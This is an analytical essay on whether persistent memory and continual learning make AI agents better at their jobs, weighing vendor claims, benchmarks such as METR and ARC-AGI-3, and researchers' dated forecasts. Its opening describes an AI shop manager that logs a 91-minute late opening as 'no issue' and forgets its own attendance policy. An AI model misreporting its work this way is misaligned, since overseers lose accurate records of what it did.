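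Forgetting explains only part of Luna's conduct. In July, after the dismissal, an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue". It may have lost track of the policy again, or it may have been too lenient, in which case better retrieval would change little. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would probably have fired the first employee much sooner.

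### Memory and dreaming as products

Businesses can buy a similar kind of memory with Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's computers and includes the harness. According to the third-party guide *Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic added memory to the service on 23 April 2026. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* explains that the agent stores its memories as ordinary files, which it reads and edits with the tools it uses for other work. Several agents can share a store. A company might let all of them read a common set of rules but let each write only to its own user's notes. A log records which agent and session produced each memory, and developers can restore an earlier version.

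Dreaming followed on 6 May, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported. Developers schedule it to run between sessions. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), it reviews past sessions and the memory store, looks for patterns and rewrites the store. Because it can read the sessions of many agents, it may find a mistake that each has made only once or twice. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or approve the changes first. A teaching guide by A2X adds that dreaming removes duplicates, checks facts and writes a new store instead of overwriting the old one.

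This design avoids some of the damage that repeated rewriting did in the laboratory, because the model can return to the original sessions and a developer can reject the new version. The model may still draw the wrong general lesson from those sessions.

Anthropic also tested whether dreaming could organise a large archive of about 350,000 documents (420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. Claude turned the archive into a wiki of linked pages. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports that performance on 25 questions improved from 13% to 48%.

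The agent that scored 13% already had a memory, a wiki built in two dreaming sessions, while the 48% came from a wiki built in 128, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. Searching the documents directly scored 54%, more than even the larger wiki, and the two together scored 61%. *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026) gives 53% for search alone, so the wiki added seven or eight points on a test of only 25 questions. It also reports no clear benefit on a task where finding a single document was usually enough. The wiki was more useful for questions that required connecting several documents about mergers and acquisitions, where Claude scored 87% with its wiki and 73% with direct search, according to Portfolio.

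Anthropic's best evidence for memory comes from the database questions in Continual Learning Bench, because that test includes a stateless baseline. IT之家 gives these average scores:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 53% |

The last column applies the formula of Asawa and colleagues, assuming a maximum score of 1. Their best result on these questions, among the systems compared earlier, was 36%. The harnesses differ, so newer models may not explain the whole difference, and Anthropic was testing a feature it sells. Still, the gain on repetitive work is substantial and supports the first claim, that persistent memory makes agents better at their work.

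ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI's best-known memory product, mostly serves a different purpose. It centers on the user, keeping facts about them and drawing on earlier conversations.

### Six times what?

The most striking figures for agent memory come from Anthropic's customers. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, uses dreaming so that its agents remember how to handle particular file types and tools. Anthropic reports that Harvey's completion rates "went up ~6x in their tests". Anthropic doesn't give the rates or the number of tasks, or say whether the comparison was with agents that had no memory or with agents that had memory but no dreaming.

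A ratio means little without its starting point. All of these improvements are sixfold:

| Completed before | Completed after | Extra tasks per 100 | Still failing per 100 | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5 | 94 | 5% |
| 5% | 30% | 25 | 70 | 26% |
| 15% | 90% | 75 | 10 | 88% |

A sixfold improvement could raise an agent's success rate from 5% to 30%, which would still leave it failing most of the time, or from 15% to 90%, which might make it ready for supervised use. The result is also less reliable when the test has few tasks. With 20 tasks, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as a rise from one success to six about 9% of the time.

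Since no completion rate can exceed 100%, a roughly sixfold increase means that Harvey's agents completed at most about 17% of the tasks beforehand. Such a low rate suggests that a few recurring obstacles may have blocked much of the work. If the accounts agent couldn't open one bank's statements, it would fail every month until it had a note explaining how, and its completion rate would then rise enormously. This would be a real benefit of memory, but it wouldn't mean that the agent had become a better accountant, or that Harvey's agents had become better at law.

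Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, reports 97% fewer "first-pass errors", 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency. The starting figures are again missing, so the 97% drop could be from 300 errors per thousand jobs to nine, or from 30 to about one. Anthropic doesn't define a first-pass error or say whether Rakuten ran the same agents on the same jobs without memory. If Rakuten compared one month with a later one, a new model, clearer instructions or easier jobs could account for part of the improvement.

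The figures for another customer, Wisedocs, are hard to combine. In its memory announcement, Anthropic credits memory with making Wisedocs's document verification 30% faster. In the later announcement, it credits a different feature, which grades the agent's work against written guidelines, with making the company's reviews 50% faster. There is no way to tell whether the second figure includes the first. In its own internal tests, Anthropic reports a 39% improvement on a search task from combining its memory tool with context editing, which clears old material out of the context window, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

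The customers' figures may be accurate, but Anthropic chose which customers to feature on pages that advertise the product, and a company whose agents got worse would be unlikely to appear there. The figures are best read as examples of what memory can do in favourable cases. Mozilla's *Building a Model Card for Sovereign, Measurable AI Memory* describes information about memory systems as scattered across documentation and marketing material, and proposes a standard form on which developers would set out their evidence.

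### Do agents get better the longer a company employs them?

Lorica recommends that companies compare their agents with stateless copies, as the laboratory tests do. The company would record accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in as familiar work recurs. Lorica notes that an agent can complete 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them.

Simply comparing new agents with long-serving ones would be misleading because of the same selection effect as in the *Continual Learning Exam*. Companies with poor results are more likely to cancel, so the average result among those that remain can rise even if no agent has learned anything.

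Company earnings would be an even weaker guide to the value of memory. If agents added little to earnings, that would be consistent with Patel's view that agents gain little from being on the job, but equally consistent with agents making too many mistakes, companies not yet having reorganised their work, or the savings going into lower prices. Even an agent with excellent memory might add nothing to earnings in its first year if the finance manager still checked every entry it made.

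## Progress by models with frozen weights, and tests of general intelligence

Scores on Vending-Bench 2 rose as models improved, although the agents' note-taking tools stayed the same. New models with frozen weights have brought very large gains on tasks that an agent can finish in a single session. If missing memory were the main limit on agents, new models should bring only modest gains.

### From one hour to sixteen

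METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate $p$ to the human working time $t$. In simplified form, the curve is

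$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since $p$ is one half when $t=h$, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at 60 minutes. In May 2026 it added an estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The horizon therefore doubled at least four times in 15 months, without any known learning in the weights after release. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the earlier part of the rise mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and improved reasoning and tool use. None of these requires an agent to remember previous jobs.

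The exact horizons are uncertain. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its suite has too few tasks that the best models fail. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

The trend itself is more robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take people two minutes. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much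 easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Fithian's result does not account for the rise from one hour to 16 hours, which lies entirely above that range.

On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the exponential trend has continued. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons double every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier ones. Going from one hour to 40 takes just over five doublings, and Astra was released about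 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which implies a doubling about every 3.4 months.

### An agent on its first day

This is strong evidence against one version of the second claim, that agents without persistent memory will be stuck on short tasks. It bears much less on Patel's version, which is about what happens after months in the same job.

METR's tasks are self-contained and each run is independent, so an agent cannot use what it learned on one task in another. METR compares its time horizons to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do, rather than someone who already knows the project. Patel complains that a model is still like a new hire after six months, but METR's tasks are far too short to measure this.

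Suppose closing a company's monthly books takes a newcomer 16 hours and an experienced employee four. An agent with a 16-hour time horizon has an even chance of closing them correctly in January. By June the newcomer can do it in four hours, while an agent without persistent memory still has only an even chance and still needs the same explanations. The agent's measured time horizon would be 16 hours whether or not it could learn the job.

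Results from real work are less impressive than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents inside the company complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. With $\beta=1$, the formula predicts that a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 83% of eight-hour tasks. Not all of OpenAI's agents ran on its best model, but that is unlikely to account for so large a difference. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the discrepancy is growing.

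Some of the shortfall may come from missing memory. An agent that joins a research project doesn't know what the team tried last week or why it gave up. But real work differs from METR's tasks in other ways. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program can score every METR task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes usually have minor consequences. The shortfall is therefore an upper limit on the effect of missing memory, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the shortfall missing memory explains. A useful experiment would give the same agents a complete record of each project and measure how far the 35% figure rises.

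Poor judgement is another candidate for the main obstacle. METR's November update included tasks on which success is hard to check. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz describes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* as very intelligent but bad at working out what the user wanted.

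It isn't obvious that a bigger archive would help with any of this. But people develop judgement partly by seeing how their earlier decisions turned out, which a stateless agent never does. The failures are compatible with both views. Letting an agent design 50 evaluations, with comments on each, would be a better test of whether memory helps than scoring its first attempt.

### ARC-AGI-3: learning an unfamiliar game

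ARC-AGI-3 does test learning from experience, over a much shorter period. Each environment is an abstract, turn-based game without instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Learning is the central requirement of that definition.

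ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 in two harnesses. Playing a game takes a long series of requests to the model. In the Standard harness, the model decides what to write in notes that carry over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management. It also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compresses the conversation when it grows long (compaction).

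| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the Provider Adapter scores much higher at every setting. Since the model and the games are the same, the difference must come from the harness.

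Memory within a task probably accounts for most of the gain. Both of OpenAI's features preserve earlier work from the same game, which the model would otherwise have to put in its notes or do again. Extra computation, a common alternative explanation for gains from memory, doesn't explain this gain, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every setting and used 49% fewer tokens in the cases that both harnesses solved.

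But ARC Prize turned on preserved reasoning and compaction together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what the preserved state contains, either. Astra may also do worse in the Standard harness simply because OpenAI built it for different conditions, even if the harness gives it all the information it needs.

Astra's notes were good. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for the objects in each game, their positions and the moves still to make. Even so, Astra did much better when the harness also kept its reasoning. This resembles the puzzle experiments in which raw records of earlier solutions worked better than the lessons a model wrote from them.

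The choice of model matters too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news stories, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, 54.9 points more than Sol, and switching harness added another 37.2 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a large benefit for Sol from preserved reasoning and compaction. If the tripling applies to Sol's 7.8%, Sol would score about 23% with OpenAI's context management, far below what Astra scored with only its notes.

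Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public for the comparison, without selecting for skill at puzzles. A model with frozen weights can therefore learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world from less experience than a typical person needs. This is some evidence against the view that real learning requires changing weights.

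These results are not evidence about memory across sessions, because the notes and the reasoning state serve only one game. The score doesn't measure whether experience from earlier games improves an agent's play in later ones. In a separate harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game and later added programs for combat and predicting patrols. An agent with persistent memory could keep such programs and try them elsewhere, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this. Its games also have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

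### A definition that gives memory ten points

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, make long-term memory an explicit requirement. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as broad and as skilled as that of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they borrow a leading theory of human intelligence, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of cognitive tests. The definition covers ten abilities, each worth ten points:

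| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to acquire new information from recent experience and keep it. One sample task, which would suit the accounts agent, is to format a balance sheet to a new standard that came up earlier in the week. Retrieval is a separate ability, which covers recalling information fluently and not making things up. Hendrycks and colleagues call storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck", because an AI without it has to relearn the context in every interaction.

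The definition weights abilities equally, however, so perfect storage would add only ten points, raising GPT-5's score from 57 to 67. Storage is the largest single gap in GPT-5's profile, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the 43 missing points. By this definition, memory is necessary for general intelligence but would not have been enough for GPT-5 to reach it.

A model newer than GPT-5 would probably score higher on reasoning and vision, but its storage score would depend on whether notes count. An agent with a notes file could do the balance-sheet task. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe long context windows and searchable databases as "capability contortions", workarounds that hide a weakness, and suggest that a proper memory might be a LoRA adapter that keeps adjusting the weights. Two graders could therefore disagree about most of the ten storage points for the same agent.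 Someone deciding whether to hire the agent would care more about whether the balance sheet is right than about where the memory is stored.

### Should a missing ability limit the whole?

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. A system that scored 90% on speed and zero on memory storage would get nine points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that an AI could reach a total of 90% and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, which doesn't fit well with adding up the scores.

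*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same two models with averages that don't let strengths make up for weaknesses. One is the geometric mean. If $x_i$ is the score on ability $i$ as a percentage, the ordinary average $A$ and the geometric mean $G$ are

$$A=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_i \qquad G=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{10}x_i\right)^{1/10}$$

A single zero makes $G$ zero. Within working memory, for example, GPT-5 scores 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on four components. Their ordinary average is 43.8%, but the paper gives a geometric mean of 1.9%. (The exact value is 0, so the calculation evidently replaces zeros with a tiny positive number.)

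The choice of rule makes a huge difference to how important memory looks. Keeping GPT-5's other nine scores fixed and varying only its memory storage gives these totals:

| Memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 57.1% | 38.6% | 1% |
| 10% | 58.0% | 48.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 62.0% | 57.0% | 30% |
| 100% | 67.0% | 61.1% | 30% |

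The ordinary average seems to undervalue memory, but the geometric mean gives too much weight to the first small amount of it. Going from no memory to 1% raises the total by 38.6 points, while going from 1% to perfect memory adds only 22.5. An assistant's first remembered fact is not worth more than everything it learns afterwards. The last column applies the engine comparison literally, so the weakest ability determines the total. Even then, a GPT-5 with good memory would be limited by speed, where it scores 30%.

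The engine comparison, taken literally, also conflicts with METR's results. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on storage, so they would rank as equals under a strict weakest-part rule. Yet Lee reports that METR measured a time horizon of four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. Lack of storage was therefore not what limited the ability to do self-contained programming tasks.

It makes more sense to ask which abilities a particular job requires. Leonard in *Memento*, who can't form new memories, can reason, drive and hold a conversation, and few people would call him unintelligent, but he couldn't close a company's accounts in December by the rules he learned in January. When work depends on weeks of accumulated context, missing memory can limit overall performance even if every other score is perfect. A METR task or an ARC-AGI-3 game barely requires persistent memory.

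Under this definition, memory could also be the "final step before AGI" without being especially powerful. If developers brought the other nine abilities up to full marks and left memory storage at zero, the total would be 90. Memory would then be the last step because developers had solved the other problems first, and it would add the same ten points that would have taken GPT-5 to 67.

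## Dated predictions by researchers and company leaders

Whether memory will be the last step before AGI depends partly on when it arrives. Several well-known people in AI have made predictions specific enough to check, at least roughly:

| Speaker | Said in | Prediction | Due | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | Even odds that AI can learn any white-collar job as well as a person | 2032 | Not due |
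| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds of the same | End of 2028 | Not due |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | It will take about a decade to fix agents' weaknesses, including the lack of continual learning | About 2035 | Not due |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | AI companies will probably release something they call continual learning | End of 2026 | Partly right |
| Dwarkesh Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years | Early to mid-2030s | Not due |
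| Sam Altman | December 2025 | OpenAI is working towards an AI that remembers your whole life | 2026 | Not reached |
| Sholto Douglas | December 2025 | Continual learning is probably solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | Depends on "solved" |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | A "good chance" that Anthropic solves continual learning | February 2027 to February 2028 | Not due |
| Dario Amodei | February 2026 | Even odds of an AI video editor that learns the job as well as a person | February 2027 to February 2029 | Not due |
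| Sam Altman | August 2026 | A useful assistant that knows the full context of your life | February 2027 | Not due |

Only three of these are due by the end of 2026, and none is a clear success.

### Remarks without a date

The table omits some of the most quoted remarks because nothing could prove them wrong. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that "we have some evidence" that continual learning is not as difficult as it seems. The interview appeared on 30 July, and in the transcript (Big Technology Podcast, 2025) he says "maybe some evidence". He expected scale and "a slightly different way of thinking about things" to solve the problem, but he didn't say when.

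In the same interview, Amodei said there was no reason developers couldn't build a context window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. More than 15 months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 with a window of 1 million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). That is less than 1% of the length he described. Amodei was describing what was possible, not promising a product, but the cost of running such a model may be a bigger obstacle than he suggested.

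When Ilya Sutskever agreed with Patel about continual learning, he identified a problem but made no forecast. Transformer also quotes Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, which could mean one year or ten. The July interview mentions Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, only in the host's paraphrase of his view that AGI might need a couple of new techniques. The paraphrase doesn't include memory or a date.

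### One test, three dates

In a June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as well as a human does. His test case is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025).

Patel gave an earlier date, 2028, for an AI that could do a small business's taxes, including emailing people who hadn't sent their invoices. The work would take a competent manager about a week. He expected AI to handle a long, messy project about four years before it could learn a job. Douglas and another Anthropic researcher, Trenton Bricken, had told him that an agent would be able to do someone's taxes by the end of 2026. Such an agent would be better evidence of progress in using computers than in memory.

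Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that he and Patel seriously disagreed only about learning on the job. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do this by the end of 2028. He expected AI systems that program better than people to speed up research, so that advances that seemed likely in 2032 would come several years earlier.

In February 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Amodei when an AI with six months' experience as his editor would be as good a choice for him as a human with the same experience. Amodei had "a hunch", which he put at about 50/50, that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. He imagined an AI that would read Patel's old interviews, the online reactions and the history of edits, question Patel's staff, and then do the job. The AI would take in months of context before starting, whereas Patel's human editors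 learned by working for him, but it would still pass Patel's test if he was equally happy with the results.

The two men also disagreed about the main obstacle. Amodei thought it was computer use, where scores on the OSWorld benchmark had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70%. Patel answered that even an AI that was excellent with computers couldn't take over a job if it didn't improve with feedback. TecAdmin, citing Anthropic's own figures, lists a score of 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on a later version, OSWorld 2.1. The scores aren't directly comparable, but if Amodei is right about the obstacle, AI video editors should soon improve a lot. If they still make the same mistakes after six months, Patel's explanation will look better.

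### Altman's two targets

The Independent reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was working towards an AI able to remember "every detail of your entire life" in 2026. It isn't clear whether 2026 was a deadline or just the year OpenAI planned to work on this. If it was a deadline, OpenAI hasn't met it.

The closest feature Business Standard describes is Computer History, which users of ChatGPT's Mac app can switch on. It builds a searchable timeline of clicks, typing and movements between apps, so that ChatGPT can recall how someone did a piece of work. But it doesn't capture sound or screenshots, so it would have no record of what a customer said on the phone.

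In August 2026, Altman told the investor Cory Levy that a descendant of ChatGPT could soon watch a user's screen, attend every meeting and record every call. When Levy asked when it might become useful, Altman said "some time within the next six months", or by about February 2027. He also said it was "only one model generation away". OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and, on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026). The one-generation deadline may therefore have already passed.

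ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes another step in this direction, OpenAI's always-on assistants, called dots, which can carry out tasks on several of a user's computers. If dots or their successors can recall a meeting from the previous month by February, without anyone having typed up notes, there will be a good case that Altman was right. But he will have been right about an assistant that knows its user, which is different from an agent that gets better at a job. Kantrowitz noted that OpenAI also has a commercial interest in building such an assistant.

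### Did anyone solve continual learning in 2026?

Sholto Douglas made the boldest prediction, saying that "probably continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces this to the No Priors podcast, whose *The 2026 AI Forecast* (2025) appeared on 19 December 2025. Transformer and gu-log both left out "probably", which makes Douglas sound more certain than he was.

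The quotation doesn't include a definition of "solved." Read strictly, the word would mean that a frontier model available to customers keeps getting better at a job through its own experience, as an employee does, and retains the improvement. It could also be read loosely to mean only that an agent writes notes in one session that help it in later ones.

Nothing on the public record meets the strict standard. TecAdmin lists June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Anthropic will keep the model available until at least November 2027, when that knowledge will be 17 months old. A fixed cutoff is what one would expect of a model with frozen weights, but it doesn't prove that the weights are frozen, because a model could learn a skill without learning any news.

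Google has come closer in the laboratory. On 27 October it published a method that gives a model a regular "sleep" (described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*). While the model is in use, fast-changing weights hold new information, as in Nested Learning. During sleep, the model takes no input and first moves this information into previously unused weights, so that it doesn't overwrite older knowledge. It then generates practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, discards the poor ones and trains on the rest. In one test, a model learned several unfamiliar languages in turn with almost no loss of the earlier ones. This is the kind of result that the strict reading requires, but Google hasn't announced the method as part of any product.

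Trajectory, a start-up with 18 employees, does sell something similar. According to Inc. Russia, Trajectory's customers connect an open model to their work software, and the platform automatically retrains the model on the feedback it collects. The weights therefore change as a result of the model's work. But these are not frontier models, and a customer list doesn't show that the improvements last. One customer is Harvey, the legal AI company that also uses Anthropic's dreaming feature, so at least one company is trying both notes and retraining.

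Patel's prediction about the label can be called partly right, mainly because Trajectory describes its product as "continual learning". But Patel was writing about the big AI companies, and Anthropic calls its comparable features "memory" and "dreaming".

On the loose reading, the prediction was already almost true when Douglas made it. In 2025, ChatGPT already remembered facts about its users, and Claude Code kept notes in text files. The prediction is meaningful only if it required notes to become much more useful during 2026, and there is some evidence that they did. With Anthropic's memory feature, Claude Opus 5.5 made about half of the possible improvement on a series of database questions.

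In February, the policy analyst Dean Ball wrote that the latest coding agents had changed his mind about how hard continual learning would be. Claude Opus 4.6 had looked through his old projects, found a problem with a dataset from two months before and planned around it. Ball saw no reason not to count this as learning on the job. The same month, Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that saved skills and context would solve continual learning well enough, and that this would be clear within the year.

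It isn't clear yet whether Douglas was right. He was if he meant that notes would become useful for repetitive work, but the evidence so far is against him if "satisfying" means that a company can leave an agent to learn a job without checking what it writes down. In tests of four newer models that managed their own notes, all four lost accuracy after an initial improvement, and Luna, the AI shop manager, forgot its own attendance policy for months.

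### Patel changes his mind

Patel shortened his forecast considerably during 2026. In December 2025, he expected AGI in "the next decade or two". In June 2026, he still called learning on the job the next big breakthrough, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that he expected superintelligence by 2030 and that it could plausibly arrive in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said "at least the better part of a decade".

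His view of AI research had changed, though no AI had passed his video editor test in the meantime. In December he had called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's learning abilities could discover how to learn from experience. By November he thought that AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He expected them to then make so much progress in one year that AI would soon match the best human experts in every field.

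This is close to the argument Kokotajlo made to him 17 months earlier. It also makes Patel's 2032 date for learning on the job look too late, because an AI that matched the best experts in every field by 2030 should be able to learn a video editor's job.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintains that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He thinks it is "totally wrong" to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. But he now thinks that missing memory, though it holds agents back in offices, won't stop them from automating AI research, after which they could solve the memory problem themselves. If he is right, memory would be a result of very rapid progress rather than its cause. The main step in this forecast is a machine that does AI research as well as the best people, and no one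 has built one yet.

Other people changed their minds for reasons that had less to do with memory. Twyman, in *Daily AI Report from D.C*, reports that Karpathy was dismissive of AI agents in October 2025 but amazed by new coding agents in December. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thought early in 2026 that progress was in a slump, but changed his mind within about two months, mainly because of Claude Opus 4.5. Both were impressed by a frozen model, which suggests that learning on the job was not the main obstacle in programming. But Karpathy's enthusiasm for coding agents doesn't mean he has withdrawn his forecast of a decade.

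### Why the dates are so far apart

Forecasters disagree partly because they use "continual learning" to mean different things. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field now largely treats it as a matter of managing context. Anyone who uses the term this way will expect a solution much sooner than someone who thinks the model's weights must change. The researcher Shibhansh Dohare told Transformer that people who post about AI often have only language models in mind, while many academics also mean robots, which face far more varied situations. A method could therefore work well for an accounts agent but not for a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

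Patel and Amodei gave different dates for the same video editor, so definitions alone can't explain their disagreement. Amodei doesn't regard learning on the job as the main limit in programming. He told Patel that the model's unfamiliarity with a company's code was not among the main complaints about Claude Code, since the model can read the code at the start of a session. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as a memory. The experiments on software repairs support Patel. If most jobs are like programming, Amodei's dates are more believable.

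Amodei also sees models before the public does. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff were using three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Amodei and Douglas may therefore have seen progress on memory that outsiders haven't. METR's main finding, however, was that Anthropic's benchmark scores were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. That rate doesn't directly show whether its models can learn a job.

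People inside a laboratory can also misjudge what they see. Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's rate of progress changed by far less. The two figures measure different things, and people who do part of their work faster still have to wait for experiments to finish. However, Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which programmers felt more productive with AI but got less done.

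A solution inside the company also might not reach customers. Amodei said in February that agents that learned on the job would bring new alignment problems, which gives Anthropic a reason to hold them back. Douglas's prediction could have come true inside Anthropic without meeting the strict reading, which requires a released model, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

People also have financial reasons to sound confident. Anthropic went public in November, in an offering worth about $93.5 billion according to FORSMILE. Months before the listing, Amodei argued both that existing methods may be enough without continual learning and that Anthropic has a good chance of solving continual learning soon. Both claims may be true, but a company that sells frozen models would also like investors to believe them.

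Start-ups that sell continual learning benefit from a different view, that today's models badly need it and a solution is within reach. Richard Sutton of Oak Lab told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with ideas from his own research. Sequoia also has a financial interest, because it led Trajectory's latest funding round. Patel sells no memory product, but his AI podcast benefits from dramatic forecasts.

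The remaining disagreement is about how well results from small models will carry over to large ones. Google tested the mathematical part of its sleep method on a model with 8 billion weights, and a technique that works at that size may fail or cost too much in a model many times larger. Sceptics such as Bing Liu have seen decades of promising small experiments that didn't lead to a general solution.

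Optimists point to reasoning instead. Amodei told the Big Technology Podcast that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle until developers trained models with reinforcement learning and let them write down their working. But Patel wrote in June 2025 that although the method looks simple in hindsight, it took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. By that standard, even if one of today's small experiments already contains the answer, a frontier model that uses it could still be a couple of years away.

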